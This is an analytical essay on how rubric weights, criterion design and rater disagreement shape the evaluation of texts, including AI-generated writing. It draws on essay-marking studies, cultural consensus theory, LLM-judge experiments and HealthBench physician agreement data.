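Suppose a hospital scores discharge letters on three precisely defined criteria. One is plain language, which means using only words from an approved list. The raters agree on every answer.

| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Every dose given is correct | Yes | Yes |
| The drug list is complete | Yes | No |
| The letter is in plain language | No | Yes |
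| Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Total with weights 5, 2, 3 | 7 | 8 |

Both letters earn the 5 points for doses, so these points cancel out. A's lead over B is the weight of a complete list minus the weight of plain language, which is 1 with the first set of weights and −1 with the second. Rereading the letters can't show which set is right.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent value completion" for naming a winner when each of two responses has some advantage, without declaring the trade-off. They tested six publicly downloadable language models with reasoning modes off or absent. They gave the models the exact results of comparing two responses on five yes-or-no criteria, and told them to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The instructions banned deciding by majority. All six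 models followed the rule whenever one response was at least as good on every criterion. But when each response had some advantage, the models still named a winner in between 9% and 81% of 1,345 cases. In 577 instances, a model chose the same response after the order was swapped, and that response always won more criteria.

With reasoning, three models made only 2 of these mistakes in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. Pan and colleagues also gave the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol pairs of texts with conflicting strengths and no rule for weighing those strengths against each other. It picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations, and 119 of those answers didn't state the assumption behind the choice.

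Equal weights are also a choice, though they may look neutral. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) compares two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly says Paris. The other is wrong but gets the higher score under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Scores under equal weights also depend on how the rubric's author divides up the criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* advises splitting a criterion about George Washington into two, one for being the first president and one for serving two terms. This makes each question more precise, but with equal weights it also doubles the points for knowing about Washington.

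Criteria that don't apply raise a similar problem. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria, with weights from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for accurate final calculations. When a criterion doesn't apply to a task, its weight is redistributed to the others in its category, so the same flaw can lower the score more in one task than in another. In the hospital's case, suppose a rater can't assess letter A's language. With the first set of weights, A scores 8 out of 8 if the software skips the criterion and 8 out of 10 if it counts the criterion as failed.

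Changing the weights may make little difference on average. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and answers fixed, varied how they were weighted and grouped, and found no consistent improvement. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compared equal weights with a benchmark's official importance weights. The official weights gave less accurate rankings in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. These results cast doubt on whether any one scheme is best. But they are averages, and most weightings agree when one text is better on nearly everything, so weights matter most for close pairs such as A and B.

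### Expert weights, profiles and partial rankings

The hospital could ask experts to set the weights. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a panel's opinion of which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, higher weights tended to go to criteria the panel considered less essential. The panel consisted of five expert personas played by a language model, so the mismatch may be the model's error rather than the experts'. Even with good experts, the total would depend on the judgment of whichever group the hospital chose to set the weights, although the answers on each criterion would not.

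Experts may not have stable weights to report. Pan and colleagues took a dataset in which people had compared responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and inferred how 80 raters weighted these criteria from up to four of each rater's choices. For two raters, no set of weights fitted their choices. For the others, the inferred weights favored one response in 106 further comparisons where the rater had a preference. In 16 of these (15%), the rater preferred the other response.

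Adding up points also assumes that strengths can make up for any weakness. If correct doses earn 5 points, a complete list 3 and plain language 2, a letter with a wrong dose that meets the other two criteria scores 5, the same as a letter that only gets the doses right. If the hospital thinks a wrong dose is worse than both other faults together, it must give doses more than 5 points or fail any letter with a wrong dose. The value of meeting one criterion can also depend on another. Plain language helps patients follow instructions, which is useful when the dose is right and dangerous when it is wrong, so no fixed number of points suits both cases.

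Another option is to publish the answers without a total. A doctor who worries most about missing drugs can then see that letter A suits her. This profile contains everything the raters agree on without adding disputed weights. But a developer who can release only one of two models has to rank them, and a reader faced with 129 answers will probably reduce them to a general impression. The author also still has to choose the criteria, and leaving one out gives it a weight of zero. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how lawyers score legal work, argues that each scoring method is a definition of quality, which leaves no neutral standard for choosing between methods.

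A third reply is to rank one text above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Any positive weights on the criteria would then give the same order. Letters A and B stay unranked. Pan and colleagues applied this rule to 30,425 comparisons in HUMAINE, a dataset of human judgments on four criteria and an overall winner. One text ranked above the other in 78% of the comparisons. Where people had also named an overall winner, the ranking differed from their choice only 0.9% of the time.

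This is a strong result, but there were only four criteria, and the halo effect may have made people's answers on them more alike. If criteria are independent, clear wins become rarer as more are added. If two letters differ on three criteria, and each criterion is equally likely to favour either letter, one letter wins on all three 25% of the time. With ten criteria, this falls to 0.2%.

The rule also works much less well with other people's answers. In the dataset on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, its result differed from a rater's overall preference in 0.6% of cases when it used that rater's own answers on the criteria, and in 28.8% when Pan and colleagues substituted the average answers of three other raters. None of these three criteria would pass the test of precision, so raters could judge them differently without anyone being mistaken.

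An evaluator can also set a range of acceptable weights and name a winner only when every weighting in the range agrees. Pan and colleagues let each HUMAINE criterion count for between 20% and 40% of the total. This decided another 756 comparisons, but 3.9% of these results disagreed with people's choices, a higher rate than among the comparisons already decided. An evaluator can also use a range to prioritize one criterion. When safety could count for up to 55%, a response that won on the other three criteria but lost on safety no longer won overall, because the other three could together count for as little as 45%.

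The hospital can rank letters A and B without exact weights. It only has to decide whether an incomplete drug list is worse than difficult language. If it decides the incomplete list is worse, A ranks higher under every weighting consistent with that decision, and anyone who objects to the ranking knows which decision to challenge.

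## How much raters share, and whether expertise increases it

The four views imply different patterns of agreement among people who score the same texts. If a text has an objective quality, careful raters' scores should be close to one value, and skilled raters' scores should be closer. If a group sets the score, raters should agree more within the group than between groups. If there are only the judgments of particular raters, even people with the same background should show lasting differences. If only precise questions have objective answers, raters should disagree mainly about overall quality. Studies of essay marking provide the longest record for checking these expectations.

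### Many marks for one essay

In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of two high-school English papers to 200 teachers and analysed 142 replies. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) reports that marks for the same paper differed by as much as 35 or 40 points out of 100. Twenty-two teachers failed one paper that the pupil's own teacher had passed.

A range depends only on the highest and lowest marks, and it grows as more people mark the paper. If the marks followed a bell curve, 142 of them would typically span a little over five standard deviations. A range of 35 to 40 points would then mean a standard deviation of about 7, with roughly two-thirds of the teachers within 7 points of the average. Marks would typically differ by less than the range suggests, but a pupil whose paper is slightly better than a pass could still fail because of who marked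 it.

Starch and Elliott repeated the exercise with a mathematics exam and expected more consistent marks, but the marks varied even more widely, according to Meadows and Billington's review of marking research. Starch and Elliott suggested that some teachers took off marks for an untidy script and others ignored it. *What We Know About Grading* adds that the teachers disagreed about as much over a single answer as over the whole exam. A narrower question doesn't help much if the markers still differ over what earns the points. Mathematics has correct answers if any subject does, so a wide spread of marks can't show that a subject lacks them.

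Brimi ran a similar study with 90 teachers in one American school district, all trained to mark with the same list of traits, such as ideas, organisation and voice. Despite this training, the 73 who marked a student's essay out of 100 gave it marks ranging from 50 to 96. Brimi had asked each teacher to build a rubric from the traits, but some did not. The student also argued in the essay that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi accepts that the teachers' own views on this may have affected their marks.

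In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students. With that many papers, they could tell a harsh marker from one who values different things, which isn't possible with only one or two. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They used nine grades and followed their own standards. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

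The 94% follows almost directly from the 0.31. Suppose each reader's grades had a standard deviation of 2. With a correlation of 0.31, the grades for a single paper would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 (2 × √0.69), and 53 such grades would typically span seven or eight steps. A larger panel with the same level of disagreement would have used even more of the scale.

More than half the variation in grades came from chance or from the preferences of individual readers. In the rest, Diederich and colleagues found "a substantial core of common agreement" on general merit, along with five "schools of thought", groups of readers who graded alike. Each school gave most weight to a different quality, either ideas, form, flavour, mechanics or wording. Realists can cite the common core, and people who think groups set the score can cite the schools. It is harder to judge how much of the variation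 supports the sceptic, because the study doesn't separate readers' lasting preferences from chance.

Some of that chance comes from tiredness. In December 1963, readers for the College Board, which runs admission tests for American colleges, marked more than 80,000 essays under instructions to judge each one as a whole. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964) reports that the reliability of a single reading averaged 0.41 but fell to 0.26 on the last day, when the readers had probably become less careful. Their taste in essays would not have changed just because the job was nearly over. The average of 0.41 is higher than the 0.31 among Diederich's readers, possibly because of the common instructions, although the readers and the papers also differed.

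### Testing for a single answer key

An anthropologist who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious has much the same problem as an evaluator. The villagers give different answers, which may or may not reflect one set of beliefs. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed cultural consensus theory, a way to find out from the answers alone.

In its simplest form, the theory applies to yes-or-no questions. Person *i* knows the answer that the culture treats as correct with probability Dᵢ, called the person's competence, and otherwise guesses. Two people who both know the answer will match. If at least one of them guesses, they match half the time. The probability Mᵢⱼ that persons *i* and *j* match is therefore

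Mᵢⱼ = DᵢDⱼ + ½(1 − DᵢDⱼ), so 2Mᵢⱼ − 1 = DᵢDⱼ

Suppose raters 1 and 2 match on 74% of the questions, raters 1 and 3 on 70%, and raters 2 and 3 on 65%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, which are the products of each pair's competences. Multiplying the two products that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 0.64, so rater 1 has a competence of 0.8. The same method, which needs no answer key, gives 0.6 for rater 2 and 0.5 for rater 3.

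Testing the theory takes at least four raters, because some set of competences will fit almost any three matching rates. If a fourth rater has a competence of 0.7, multiplying it by the competences of the first three gives 0.56, 0.42 and 0.35. We can split four raters into two pairs in three ways. If they all draw on one answer key, multiplying the two pairs' products must give the same number for each split. Here 0.48 × 0.35, 0.40 × 0.42 and 0.56 × 0.30 all equal 0.168. If the raters formed two camps with different keys, pairs within a camp would match more often than pairs across camps, so the three numbers would differ.

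For larger panels, researchers use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors that could explain all the agreements between raters. They usually conclude that raters share one answer key if the first factor accounts for at least three times as much variation as the second and no rater has negative competence. Dawid and Skene's method for estimating hidden labels assumes a single key, so an evaluator could run this test before relying on the method.

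The essay studies measure agreement by correlations between readers instead of matching rates. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, analysed the marks that 20 readers gave to 38 essays and found one large general factor and three weak ones. The weak factors might have been schools of thought or chance, and 38 essays are too few to tell. With that many essays, two readers with nothing in common would typically show a correlation about 0.16 away from zero, compared with 0.06 on the 300 papers in the later study by Diederich and colleagues. The evidence for the five schools found in that study is therefore stronger.

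A panel can pass the three-to-one rule even when its readers are divided into camps. Suppose 20 readers form two camps of ten, with a correlation of 0.40 between readers in the same camp and 0.25 between readers in different camps. The first factor then accounts for 7.1 of the 20 units of variance and the second for 2.1, a ratio of more than three to one. A panel can also pass when its readers share rather little. If every pair of readers correlated at exactly 0.31, the data would contain only one standard, yet 69% of the variation in each reader's grades would come from something else.

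The test also finds only the culture's answer key. Villagers who all held the same false belief about an illness would pass easily, as would readers who had all learned the same rules about prose. A good result therefore supports realism no better than it supports the view that a group sets the score.

### Separating items from people

Chew and colleagues propose a test with a second round, in which annotators judge one another's labels. The researchers applied it to VariErr, a dataset for natural language inference. In this task, an annotator reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and gave a written reason for each label. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the labels and reasons, without being told who had written them, and accepted or rejected each one.

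Chew and colleagues model the log-odds that a judge accepts a label as an average level plus four influences:

log-odds of acceptance = average + item + judge + labeller + labeller–judge pair

Here the judge is the annotator reviewing a label. If everyone is trying to find the same truth, some items will confuse all of them, and who wrote or reviewed the label should matter little, so the item variance should be much larger than the others. If annotators each have their own truth, acceptance should depend on the people involved. One judge might regularly accept Anna's labels and reject Ben's, while another does the opposite, which would make the pair variance large.

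| Source of variation | What a large variance means | Variance in VariErr |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Judges reject labels more often for some items than for others | 0.94 |
| Judge | Some judges accept more labels than others do | 1.16 |
| Labeller | Judges accept some people's labels more often than other people's | 0.02 |
| Labeller–judge pair | Some judges favour the labels of particular people | 0.23 |

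Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a shared one. Their numbers only partly support this. By their own formula, the labeller and pair variances should far exceed the item variance, but they total 0.25, while the item variance is 0.94. The largest variance is between judges, and it measures how strict they are. On an average item, a typical judge accepts about 90% of labels, and a judge one standard deviation stricter accepts about 76%. Two people can differ in strictness while agreeing completely about which labels are better.

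The pair variance is better evidence for individual truths, but it could also arise if people tend to accept their own labels. Four labellers and four judges make 16 pairs, and in four of these the judge is reviewing their own labels. That tendency would put the pair variance above zero even without any camps.

Another result from Chew and colleagues fits the sceptic's view more closely. A typical annotator later rejected only about 7% of their own labels. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times higher, yet the odds that the annotator later rejected it were about a third lower. So annotators seem to have been more content with their labels on the items they disagreed about most. The ninefold figure is less impressive than it looks, because Chew and colleagues used the annotations themselves to decide which items were ambiguous. The lower rate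 of self-rejection doesn't follow as obviously from that method.

Four annotators are very few for estimating how much people differ. Even if we knew exactly how strict each of the four was, a variance of 1.16 among them would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 16 for the variance among annotators in general. Chew and colleagues also warn that two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut, such as looking for words the two statements share.

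Judging inference is also a poor proxy for judging prose. The inference task has three defined answers, and a logician could settle many of the cases. Nobody has defined "well written" as precisely, and readers may share more or less of a standard for it than these annotators shared for implication. Finding out would require running both rounds with dozens of readers and a set of stories.

### Lasting taste and passing moods

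Researchers can measure private taste by having the same people rate the same texts twice. Suppose we remove differences in severity and divide the variance of a single rating into a shared part, a private part and chance, which add up to 1. The correlation between two people's ratings equals the shared part, because that is all their ratings have in common. The correlation between one person's ratings on two occasions equals the shared part plus the private part. Subtracting the first correlation from the second therefore gives the private part.

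For ratings of how dominant faces look, these two correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so the shared part was 0.37, the private part 0.25 and chance 0.38. The shared part made up about 60% of what stayed consistent when people rated the faces again. If people remembered some of their earlier ratings, the true private part is smaller than 0.25.

An inquiry that Sir Philip Hartog led in Britain was an early test of whether marks for written work are stable. According to the United Press Association's *Chance of Pass*, a 1935 news report, fourteen experienced examiners marked fifteen school-leaving scripts that had all received the same moderate mark from the examining authority. Between them, they gave the scripts more than 40 different marks. When they marked the scripts again 12 to 19 months later, they changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases (44%).

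An examiner who reverses nearly half of their verdicts hardly has a settled view of these scripts, which is a problem for a sceptic who wants to replace the panel's average with the individual examiner's judgment. But the inquiry used scripts of similar, middling standard, for which a small change in the mark can change the verdict. The examiners would probably have been more consistent about very good and very bad scripts. We would need to compare the 44% with how often two different examiners gave the same script different verdicts to separate lasting differences between examiners from chance. If the two rates were equal, none of the disagreement would be due to lasting differences in taste.

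Developers who compare language models have a problem like Hartog's, because most of the texts they compare are competent. A study could measure how much of a reader's verdict is that reader's own consistent judgment by having readers score the same generated stories twice, far enough apart that they forget their first scores. It would have to leave out garbled stories, which everyone marks down both times.

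### Two kinds of reader

People who compare stories by language models with stories by human writers disagree about which are better. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suggest that differences between readers explain much of the disagreement. They combined five datasets in which 101 people rated 1,471 stories and film synopses. Business students and online workers judged two of the datasets, literature students judged one, and critics or professional writers judged the other two. Lay readers in one dataset preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons. The literature students preferred it in 23%, and the two expert groups in 13% and 2%.

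Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, vocabulary and how much the emotional tone varied. For each reader, they trained a separate model to predict from these features which of two texts the reader would prefer, and recorded how much each feature contributed to the predictions. They then sorted the readers into two clusters by these contributions.

Most lay readers fell into one cluster, where sentence structure, vocabulary and readability best predicted preferences. Most experts fell into the other, where range of topics, rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes of emotional tone mattered more. The literature students were divided between the two. Marco and colleagues did not use expertise to form the clusters, so the match with expertise was not built into the method.

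The cause of the match is less clear, because each dataset had one kind of reader and its own kind of text. The lay readers in one dataset compared synopses by amateurs with synopses by a small language model, while the experts in another compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by GPT-4 and other models. A feature can help predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the texts the reader saw, so some of the critics and business students might have changed clusters if they had exchanged datasets.

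The students provide the best evidence against this explanation, though it is limited. They all worked on one dataset and still ended up in different clusters, but ten students shared 65 stories with two raters for each, so a student read about 13 stories on average. That is very few for estimating the importance of 17 features, and some of the division between the students may be noise.

The profiles also leave out the direction of a preference. If one reader loves long sentences and another hates them, sentence length will predict both readers' choices equally well, and the two can end up in the same cluster. Marco and colleagues infer the direction afterwards from the average features of the texts each group favoured. So readers with the same profile pay attention to similar features but may disagree about which story is better.

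### Experts and lay judges on the same pages

A fairer comparison gives both groups the same texts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 trained writers to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. Three language models from 2024 did the same task with the same instructions and sample passages. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on the collected books of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

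The 28 writers and 131 college-educated lay people then acted as judges, and no writer judged their own work. Each judge saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content, and didn't know which was which. Three experts and five lay judges voted on each pair. The table shows how often the majority preferred the AI passage.

| | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, models given instructions and samples | 17.3% | 56.0% |
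| Writing quality, model fine-tuned on the author's books | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closeness to the author's style, instructions and samples | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned | 81.1% | 80.0% |

The two groups differed widely on the quality of the first set of AI passages but only slightly on the second. The experts could not have known that the method had changed, so they must have been responding to something in the text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon think fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrases that had put the experts off. The lay judges' 56% is not a clear preference, since 150 coin tosses would often split at least that unevenly.

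Experts also agreed with one another much more than lay judges did. Their kappa for writing quality was between 0.41 and 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for lay judges. If human and AI passages had won equally often, two experts would have chosen the same passage roughly 70% to 84% of the time, and two lay judges only 54% to 61% of the time. A majority vote of five lay judges can therefore hide how little they agreed, which was only slightly more than expected by chance.

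The lay judges' lower agreement may reflect more varied tastes or more chance variation in their votes, and the data can't separate the two because each judge voted on a passage only once. Suppose a lay reader's scores correlate at 0.4 with their own earlier scores and at 0.2 with another reader's. If training only makes people read more consistently, the two figures might rise to 0.8 and 0.4. Agreement between readers would double, but shared taste would still account for half of the stable variation in a reader's scores. If training makes tastes more alike, the correlation between readers will rise proportionally more than each reader's correlation with their own earlier scores. Having the same judges vote again a few months later would show which had happened.

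The judges' written reasons suggest that the two groups looked for different things. Lay judges often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. Experts wrote more, 126 words on average against 79, and discussed the narrator's perspective, imagery and syntax. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for them. That would be a mistake in judging style, but many readers may have the same complaint about the quality of Wallace's own writing.

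Afterwards, 21 of the writers learned which of the passages they had preferred were by AI. One worried about having looked "primarily for just readability" and passed over something more original. By the sceptic's standard, a verdict is an error if the rater would withdraw it on reflection. But this writer had learned nothing new about the text, only who or what had produced it, so the second thoughts may concern AI more than the passage.

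### Quality or a shared training

The 28 experts all lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35 years old, and 27 of them had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts in writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon themselves describe how such programmes have spread particular ideas of good writing, including the slogan "Show, don't tell". In their example of two experts who gave the same reason for a choice, both objected that an imitation of Annie Ernaux explained too much. The two may have noticed the same flaw or learned the same rule. The passage does contain the explanations, but, as with the iron in Hume's story about the wine, their presence doesn't prove that they make it worse.

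However, shared training doesn't always lead to agreement. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 26 professional writers, many through similar programmes, to judge whether individual expressions in short passages of fiction were novel and whether they fitted their context. The paper reports a kappa of 0.78 for novelty and 0.72 for fit, which looks better than the agreement on whole passages.

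They used a version of kappa that assumes chance agreement of 50% on a yes-or-no question, because ordinary kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is rare. But the writers called only 7% of expressions novel. Two people who each marked 7% of expressions at random would agree 87% of the time, mostly on what isn't novel, and would get a kappa of 0.74 on this version. A simpler count also suggests that the writers agreed little on which expressions were novel. At least one writer called 589 of the 2,783 expressions (21%) novel. That figure would be about 20% if three writers had each marked 7% at random, and 7% if they had agreed perfectly.

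These writers hardly agreed about which phrases were novel, but writers with similar backgrounds agreed fairly well about which passage was better. Wells found the same contrast in his judges' rankings of American authors, and the same two explanations could apply here. The writers may perceive merit before they find reasons for it, or they may have learned a general preference from their training.

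The older essay study gives a little evidence on whether each profession has its own standard, because its readers came from six professions. Diederich and colleagues found that readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. If each profession had its own standard, lawyers should have agreed best with other lawyers. The result is what we would expect if everyone applied one standard and the English teachers applied it more consistently. For example, if each lawyer's grades correlated at 0.5 with the common standard and each English teacher's at 0.6, two lawyers' grades would correlate at 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), and a lawyer's and a teacher's at 0.30 (0.5 × 0.6).

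But the lawyers and executives had all been taught by English teachers, and a standard can be widely shared because almost everyone has had the same lessons. If these raters learned at school what a good essay looks like, English teachers would still be the best guide to the common standard, and the correlations would be the same.

To test whether experts agree because of a text's quality or because of their shared training, a researcher needs experts who learned in different ways. Novelists who never took a writing course, editors of popular fiction, and critics from another literary tradition could all judge the same passages. If experts agree as well across these backgrounds as within them, shared training can't explain their agreement. If they agree much less across backgrounds, the drop is what shared training adds to agreement, and a realist can claim at most the remaining agreement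 as evidence of quality.

An experiment could randomly assign half of a group of beginners to a course that teaches them to value restraint and implication, and the other half to a course that teaches them to value fullness and explanation. Afterwards, the members of each half would probably agree with one another more than before. If the two halves then reached opposite verdicts on the same stories, this increased agreement would be a result of what they had been taught. If the two halves also came to agree more with each other, especially on stories to which neither lesson applied, they would have learned something from practice in reading that the lessons didn't teach.

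Sibley thought critics support a verdict by pointing out features until other people see them too, which suggests another test. One group of lay readers could read two passages with an expert's reasons for preferring one, while another group read the same passages with equally detailed but invented reasons for preferring the other. If only the expert's reasons changed readers' minds, and the change lasted when they reread the passages months later, the expert would probably have noticed something they had missed. If the invented reasons worked just as well, the readers were deferring to anyone who sounded like an expert.

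## Whether precise rubrics bring agreement, and what they leave out

An expert who can give reasons for a verdict can also write them into a rubric before rating begins. If only precise questions have objective answers, raters should agree when they score a text on precise criteria, even if they disagree about the text as a whole.

### Physicians with the same criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests language models on 5,000 realistic conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A response earns 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and loses 8 if it tells a patient who missed a dose of the blood thinner warfarin to take a double dose. The model GPT-4.1 decides which criteria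 the response meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the most points a response could earn.

Physicians also judged responses against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so their agreement can be measured. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one response checked against one criterion. Most cases had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

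The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but they said "met" 77% of the time, so they would often have matched by chance. Suppose two physicians each pass 77% of cases and disagree on 22.5%. They then both pass 65.75% and both fail 11.75%. When one fails a case, the other also fails it only about half the time (11.75 ÷ 23 = 51%).

For this reason, HealthBench measures agreement with macro F1, which treats the two verdicts separately. The F1 for a verdict is the number of cases in which both raters give it, divided by the average number of times each rater gives it. For these two physicians, F1 is 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met". Macro F1 is the mean of the two, 0.68. Agnoli and colleagues found almost the same agreement, 0.681, among real physicians in a sample of 3,000 graded examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more, at 0.707, close to the 0.709 that OpenAI had reported.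 *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found the reverse on 52 cases from the original benchmark, with 0.667 to 0.674 for automated judges and 0.728 for physicians with one another. With so few cases, the reversal could be due to chance.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 15.8% of the variation in verdicts to the criterion and 2.4% to how strict the physician was. The remaining 81.8%, which they treat as noise in individual judgments, also includes real differences between responses that both physicians noticed, because their model has no term for the case. On the figures above, two physicians' verdicts on the same case correlate at about 0.36. Of this, 0.16 comes from the criterion and the other 0.20 from differences between cases that physicians agree on. Rater-specific judgment and chance still account for about 62% of the variation, and we can't separate the two because each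 physician judged a case only once.

The choice of criterion accounts for only 3.9% of the variation in whether physicians split. A split on a single case is a yes-or-no outcome that depends heavily on chance, so even this small share can reflect sizable differences between criteria. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so physicians might split on 14% of cases with one criterion and 31% with another. Criteria with more value-laden wording produced slightly more splits. Three language models, voting by majority, classified about 70% of the requirements in these shared criteria as normative rather than factual or procedural. Most are therefore less precise than the one about antibiotics, and physicians may agree more often on criteria as precise as that one.

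Missing information made a clearer difference. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times higher, which would raise a 20% chance to 39%. When medicine had no settled answer, the odds hardly changed. Physicians can agree that a response admits the uncertainty in an open medical question, but they have to guess whether its advice suits a patient whose age and other illnesses the conversation doesn't mention. This fits the condition that the evidence needed to answer a precise question must be in the text or a named source.

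### A concrete topic is not a precise question

Rao and Callison-Burch tested their Autorubric software on 100 chatbot conversations written by a language model, each labelled on six criteria. To see how stable the labels were, they had 50 of the conversations labelled again without access to the original labels.

| Criterion | Options | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Four levels | 0.870 (weighted) |
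| Satisfaction | Four levels | 0.781 (weighted) |
| Helpfulness | Four levels | 0.777 (weighted) |
| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | 0.622 |
| Specificity | Four levels | 0.565 (weighted) |
| Response length | Too brief, too verbose, just right | 0.506 |

Length is about as concrete as a property of text can be, yet it has the lowest figure. To compare it with the others, we need to know how kappa works:

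κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often raters use each label. In the full set, 66% of responses are "just right", 20% "too brief" and 14% "too verbose". Two annotators who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree 50% of the time (0.66² + 0.20² + 0.14²). A kappa of 0.506 then means that the actual annotators agreed on about 75% of responses.

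The naturalness figure is a weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements in proportion to the square of the distance between ratings. On the four-level scale, a one-step disagreement counts a ninth as much as a three-step one. Given how common each level is in the full set, annotators who matched on 75% of responses and were one step apart on the rest would get a weighted kappa of 0.87. So the 0.870 for naturalness and the 0.506 for length could come from the same rate of exact agreement. Without the weighting, those naturalness ratings would score about 0.65, which is still higher than length because annotators match by chance less often when they spread their answers over four levels.

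The audit also covered only fifty conversations, and the original labels came from the process that created them, so the comparison is not between two independent readers. The conversations include deliberate failures, such as robotic lists and piles of disclaimers, which may make unnatural prose easier to spot than usual. Even so, the audit does not support the idea that raters agree better whenever the topic is concrete. Whether a response is "too brief" depends on what its reader needs, unless the rubric sets a word limit.

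Rao and Callison-Burch also had two automated judges check research reports against yes-or-no criteria. The judges disagreed on 21.5% of 2,793 verdicts. The disagreement rate was 27.9% for criteria about critical analysis, such as whether a report assesses a method's limitations, and 14.8% for criteria that require a list. It was highest, at 36.7%, for criteria with a numerical threshold, although this covers only 30 verdicts.

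In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, Cochran (2026) found that agreement varied much more between criteria. The study compares two systems that answer questions about 24 research papers, one by retrieving passages from the papers and the other by browsing a wiki that a language model compiled from them. Two automated judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 26 answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria. Their rank correlation was 0.81 for connecting findings from at least two papers, the most concretely defined criterion. It was 0.65 for structure, 0.41 for noticing conflicts between papers, and 0.04 for groundedness, which is how well the whole answer traces back to its sources.

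The difference between 0.81 and 0.04 is unlikely to be chance, even with 26 answers, but concreteness may not be the only cause. On connecting papers, the wiki's answers averaged about 9.7 and the other system's 5.3. When two judges both notice one large difference, their scores will correlate highly, as raters' scores do when some of the texts are garbled. Cochran also took the difference between each judge's scores for the two systems on each question and correlated those differences, which removes the wiki's overall advantage. The correlation was then 0.71 for connecting papers and 0.30 to 0.32 for the other three criteria. The most concrete criterion still had the highest correlation, but the other three were no longer clearly ordered.

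A later stage of the same study gives better evidence that precision brings agreement. It replaced the broad question about groundedness with many small ones. Two people read 100 claims from the answers and judged whether the cited source supported each one. They agreed on 94 (kappa 0.81). They were not the judges who had disagreed about whole answers, so the change of judges may explain part of the improvement. An automated scorer agreed with one of the two people on only 69 claims and with the other on only 65, usually because it called a claim partly supported when they called it supported.

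*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) covers 631 answers by German students and 103 criteria, including eight total scores. Most of the criteria are yes-or-no questions with definite content, such as whether a medical student names the most likely diagnosis. On 91 of the 103, agreement stayed the same or rose when the best combination of model and prompt replaced one human rater. Choosing the best of dozens of combinations overstates how well the models do, though, and replacing a rater can hardly lower agreement when the raters already disagree.

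### Agreement on the total, disagreement on the parts

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the scores that three students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 Korean essays, six by school pupils and 24 by language models. The rubric had 16 criteria worth a total of 100 points. The intraclass correlation between single readers, a measure of agreement that counts differences in severity as error, was 0.61 for the total score. It was only 0.09 for natural Korean phrasing, and 0.19 and 0.16 for the two creativity criteria.

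Readers gave 5 points for natural phrasing if the phrasing was appropriate and 0 if it wasn't. One reader gave every model a higher average than the pupils, while another gave every model a lower one. Limiting readers to two options doesn't help if they disagree about what "appropriate" means.

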